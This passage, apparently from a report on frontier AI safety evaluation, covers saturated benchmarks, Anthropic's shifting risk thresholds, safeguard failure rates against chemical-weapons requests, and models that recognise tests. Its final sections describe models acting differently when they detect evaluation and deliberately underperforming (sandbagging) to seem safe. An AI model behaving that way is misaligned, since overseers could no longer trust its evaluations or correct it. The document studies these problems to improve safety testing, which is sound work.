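The Cybench scores showed no difference in capability between the models, but the newer one succeeded more than five times as often on the Firefox test. Outside testers also found that it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on their private network from start to finish. According to the summary, Anthropic decided against a general release because of the model's offensive potential and gave access to selected partners instead.

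### What developers use instead

When tests can no longer rule out a danger, someone still has to decide whether to release the model. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that, for Opus 4.6, the judgement on autonomous AI research rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees and qualitative impressions. People who use a model every day know things about it that a benchmark misses, but 16 is a small sample and employees have an interest in the release. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of staff and had all agreed, the 95% upper bound on the share of all staff who disagreed would be 17%.

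Anthropic then changed the policy. According to *Section 2* of the online summary, the version adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on yes/no capability thresholds and more on overall risk assessments, which Anthropic publishes in regular reports. The change is understandable, since a threshold test that every model passes can't guide a decision. It also gives Anthropic more room for judgement.

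Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its assessment of misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, on eight main claims. One is that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and another is that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if it existed. If the chance of hidden misalignment were 2% and safeguards failed 40% of the time, for example, the risk of catastrophe would be 0.8%. No test can measure a figure like the 2% directly, so part of the argument relies on experience with earlier models.

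Developers can also compare a new model with one they have already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May 2026) mainly concludes that the model does not advance beyond the company's most capable one. If a stronger model was safe to release under certain safeguards, a weaker one should be too. This reasoning is sound provided the tests can distinguish the stronger model from the weaker one, which saturated tests cannot do.

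Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 combines several kinds of evidence. On biological and chemical weapons, the model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Claude Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for developing novel weapons. On AI research, its abilities were "at or slightly above" those of Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic's internal measures did not show that AI had doubled the pace of development for a sustained period. Results from outside tests were consistent with these findings.

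Known weaknesses are probably the best evidence here, because they identify something the model can't do. Comparison with a previous model is weaker evidence, because if each release is slightly better than the last, ten releases can add up to a large gain that no single comparison shows.

In its September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported testing a version of the model with reduced safety training in a simulated covert influence campaign. The score fell within the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation, though Anthropic noted that the test was a simulation and appeared saturated. Three weeks later, it reported that Opus 5.5 scored above Claude Opus 5 and slightly below Mythos 5.1 on the same test. A test near its ceiling may still separate some models, but two models with slightly different scores may be effectively tied.

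Critics worry that developers will reinterpret or rewrite thresholds once a model crosses them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects that any leading laboratory would change a threshold that its model crossed in a way that seemed harmless. The August report included updated thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons. Mowshowitz considers the new research threshold acceptable but worries that the weapons threshold is too narrow, because it depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts.

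### From dangerous abilities to safeguards

When a developer can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the safety case depends more on safeguards that stop people from using that ability. For example, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with expanded protections against biological misuse. If such safeguards rarely fail, evaluators again face the problem of measuring rare failures.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes independent tests of safeguards on models from several developers. In November 2026, it reported that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Expressed as scores for good behaviour, these results are 98.6% and 94.3%, a gap of about four points.

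If attempts were independent, the chances of at least one failure would be 13% and 44% after ten attempts, and 76% and 99.7% after 100. The gap would grow to 31 percentage points and then shrink to 24 as the weaker safeguard approached certain failure. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures illustrate the calculation and do not predict how either model would perform under repeated attempts.

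### Is pass/fail enough for a safety decision?

A release decision has only a few possible outcomes, so a safety test arguably needs only a pass mark. If a hospital requires fewer than one failure in 1,000 uses, about 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to approve a system. The hospital doesn't need to know whether the true rate is one in 10,000 or one in a million. This resembles equivalence testing, except that it checks only an upper limit on the failure rate.

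Unlike a graded score, a fixed threshold also lets outsiders check whether a developer kept its word, provided the developer committed to the threshold in advance. Critics of Anthropic's changing thresholds point out that it is harder to hold a developer to an overall assessment of risk.

A pass-or-fail result leaves out too much when a test is much easier than the danger it stands for. The 100-fold speed-up threshold was supposed to give early warning. A pass mark would have recorded only that Opus 4.6 crossed it, while the measured 427-fold speed-up also showed that the model was well beyond the 300-fold mark. Similarly, measured failure rates on tests of good behaviour can reveal that a new model fails ten times as often as the last one, even though both meet the standard. Developers can keep a fixed rule for the decision and still publish the numbers behind it.

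### When a system recognises the test

A perfect score is less reassuring if the system behaved well because it detected that it was being tested. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. On this and two other measures of test awareness, the rates for their simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real conversations.

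A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one while working. In 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations. The true rate of recognition may be higher, since a model can notice a test without writing that down.

More trials don't solve this problem. Suppose a system never fails when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of them. Only about three of 300 trials would then resemble real use. If those three are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate in real use is 63%, not the 1% that 300 such trials would give. Replies to real conversations are much better evidence, even if there are fewer of them.

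A system could look safe on a test of dangerous abilities by failing on purpose, so a low score may understate what it can do. A high score is hard to explain this way, although the system may have cheated or memorised the answers. Anthropic considers it unlikely that a model would hide its abilities without ever mentioning it in its visible reasoning. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, doubts that anyone should count on this remaining true. Anthropic's August risk report lists as limitations that its models may be more aware of tests than it believes and may have stronger hidden abilities.
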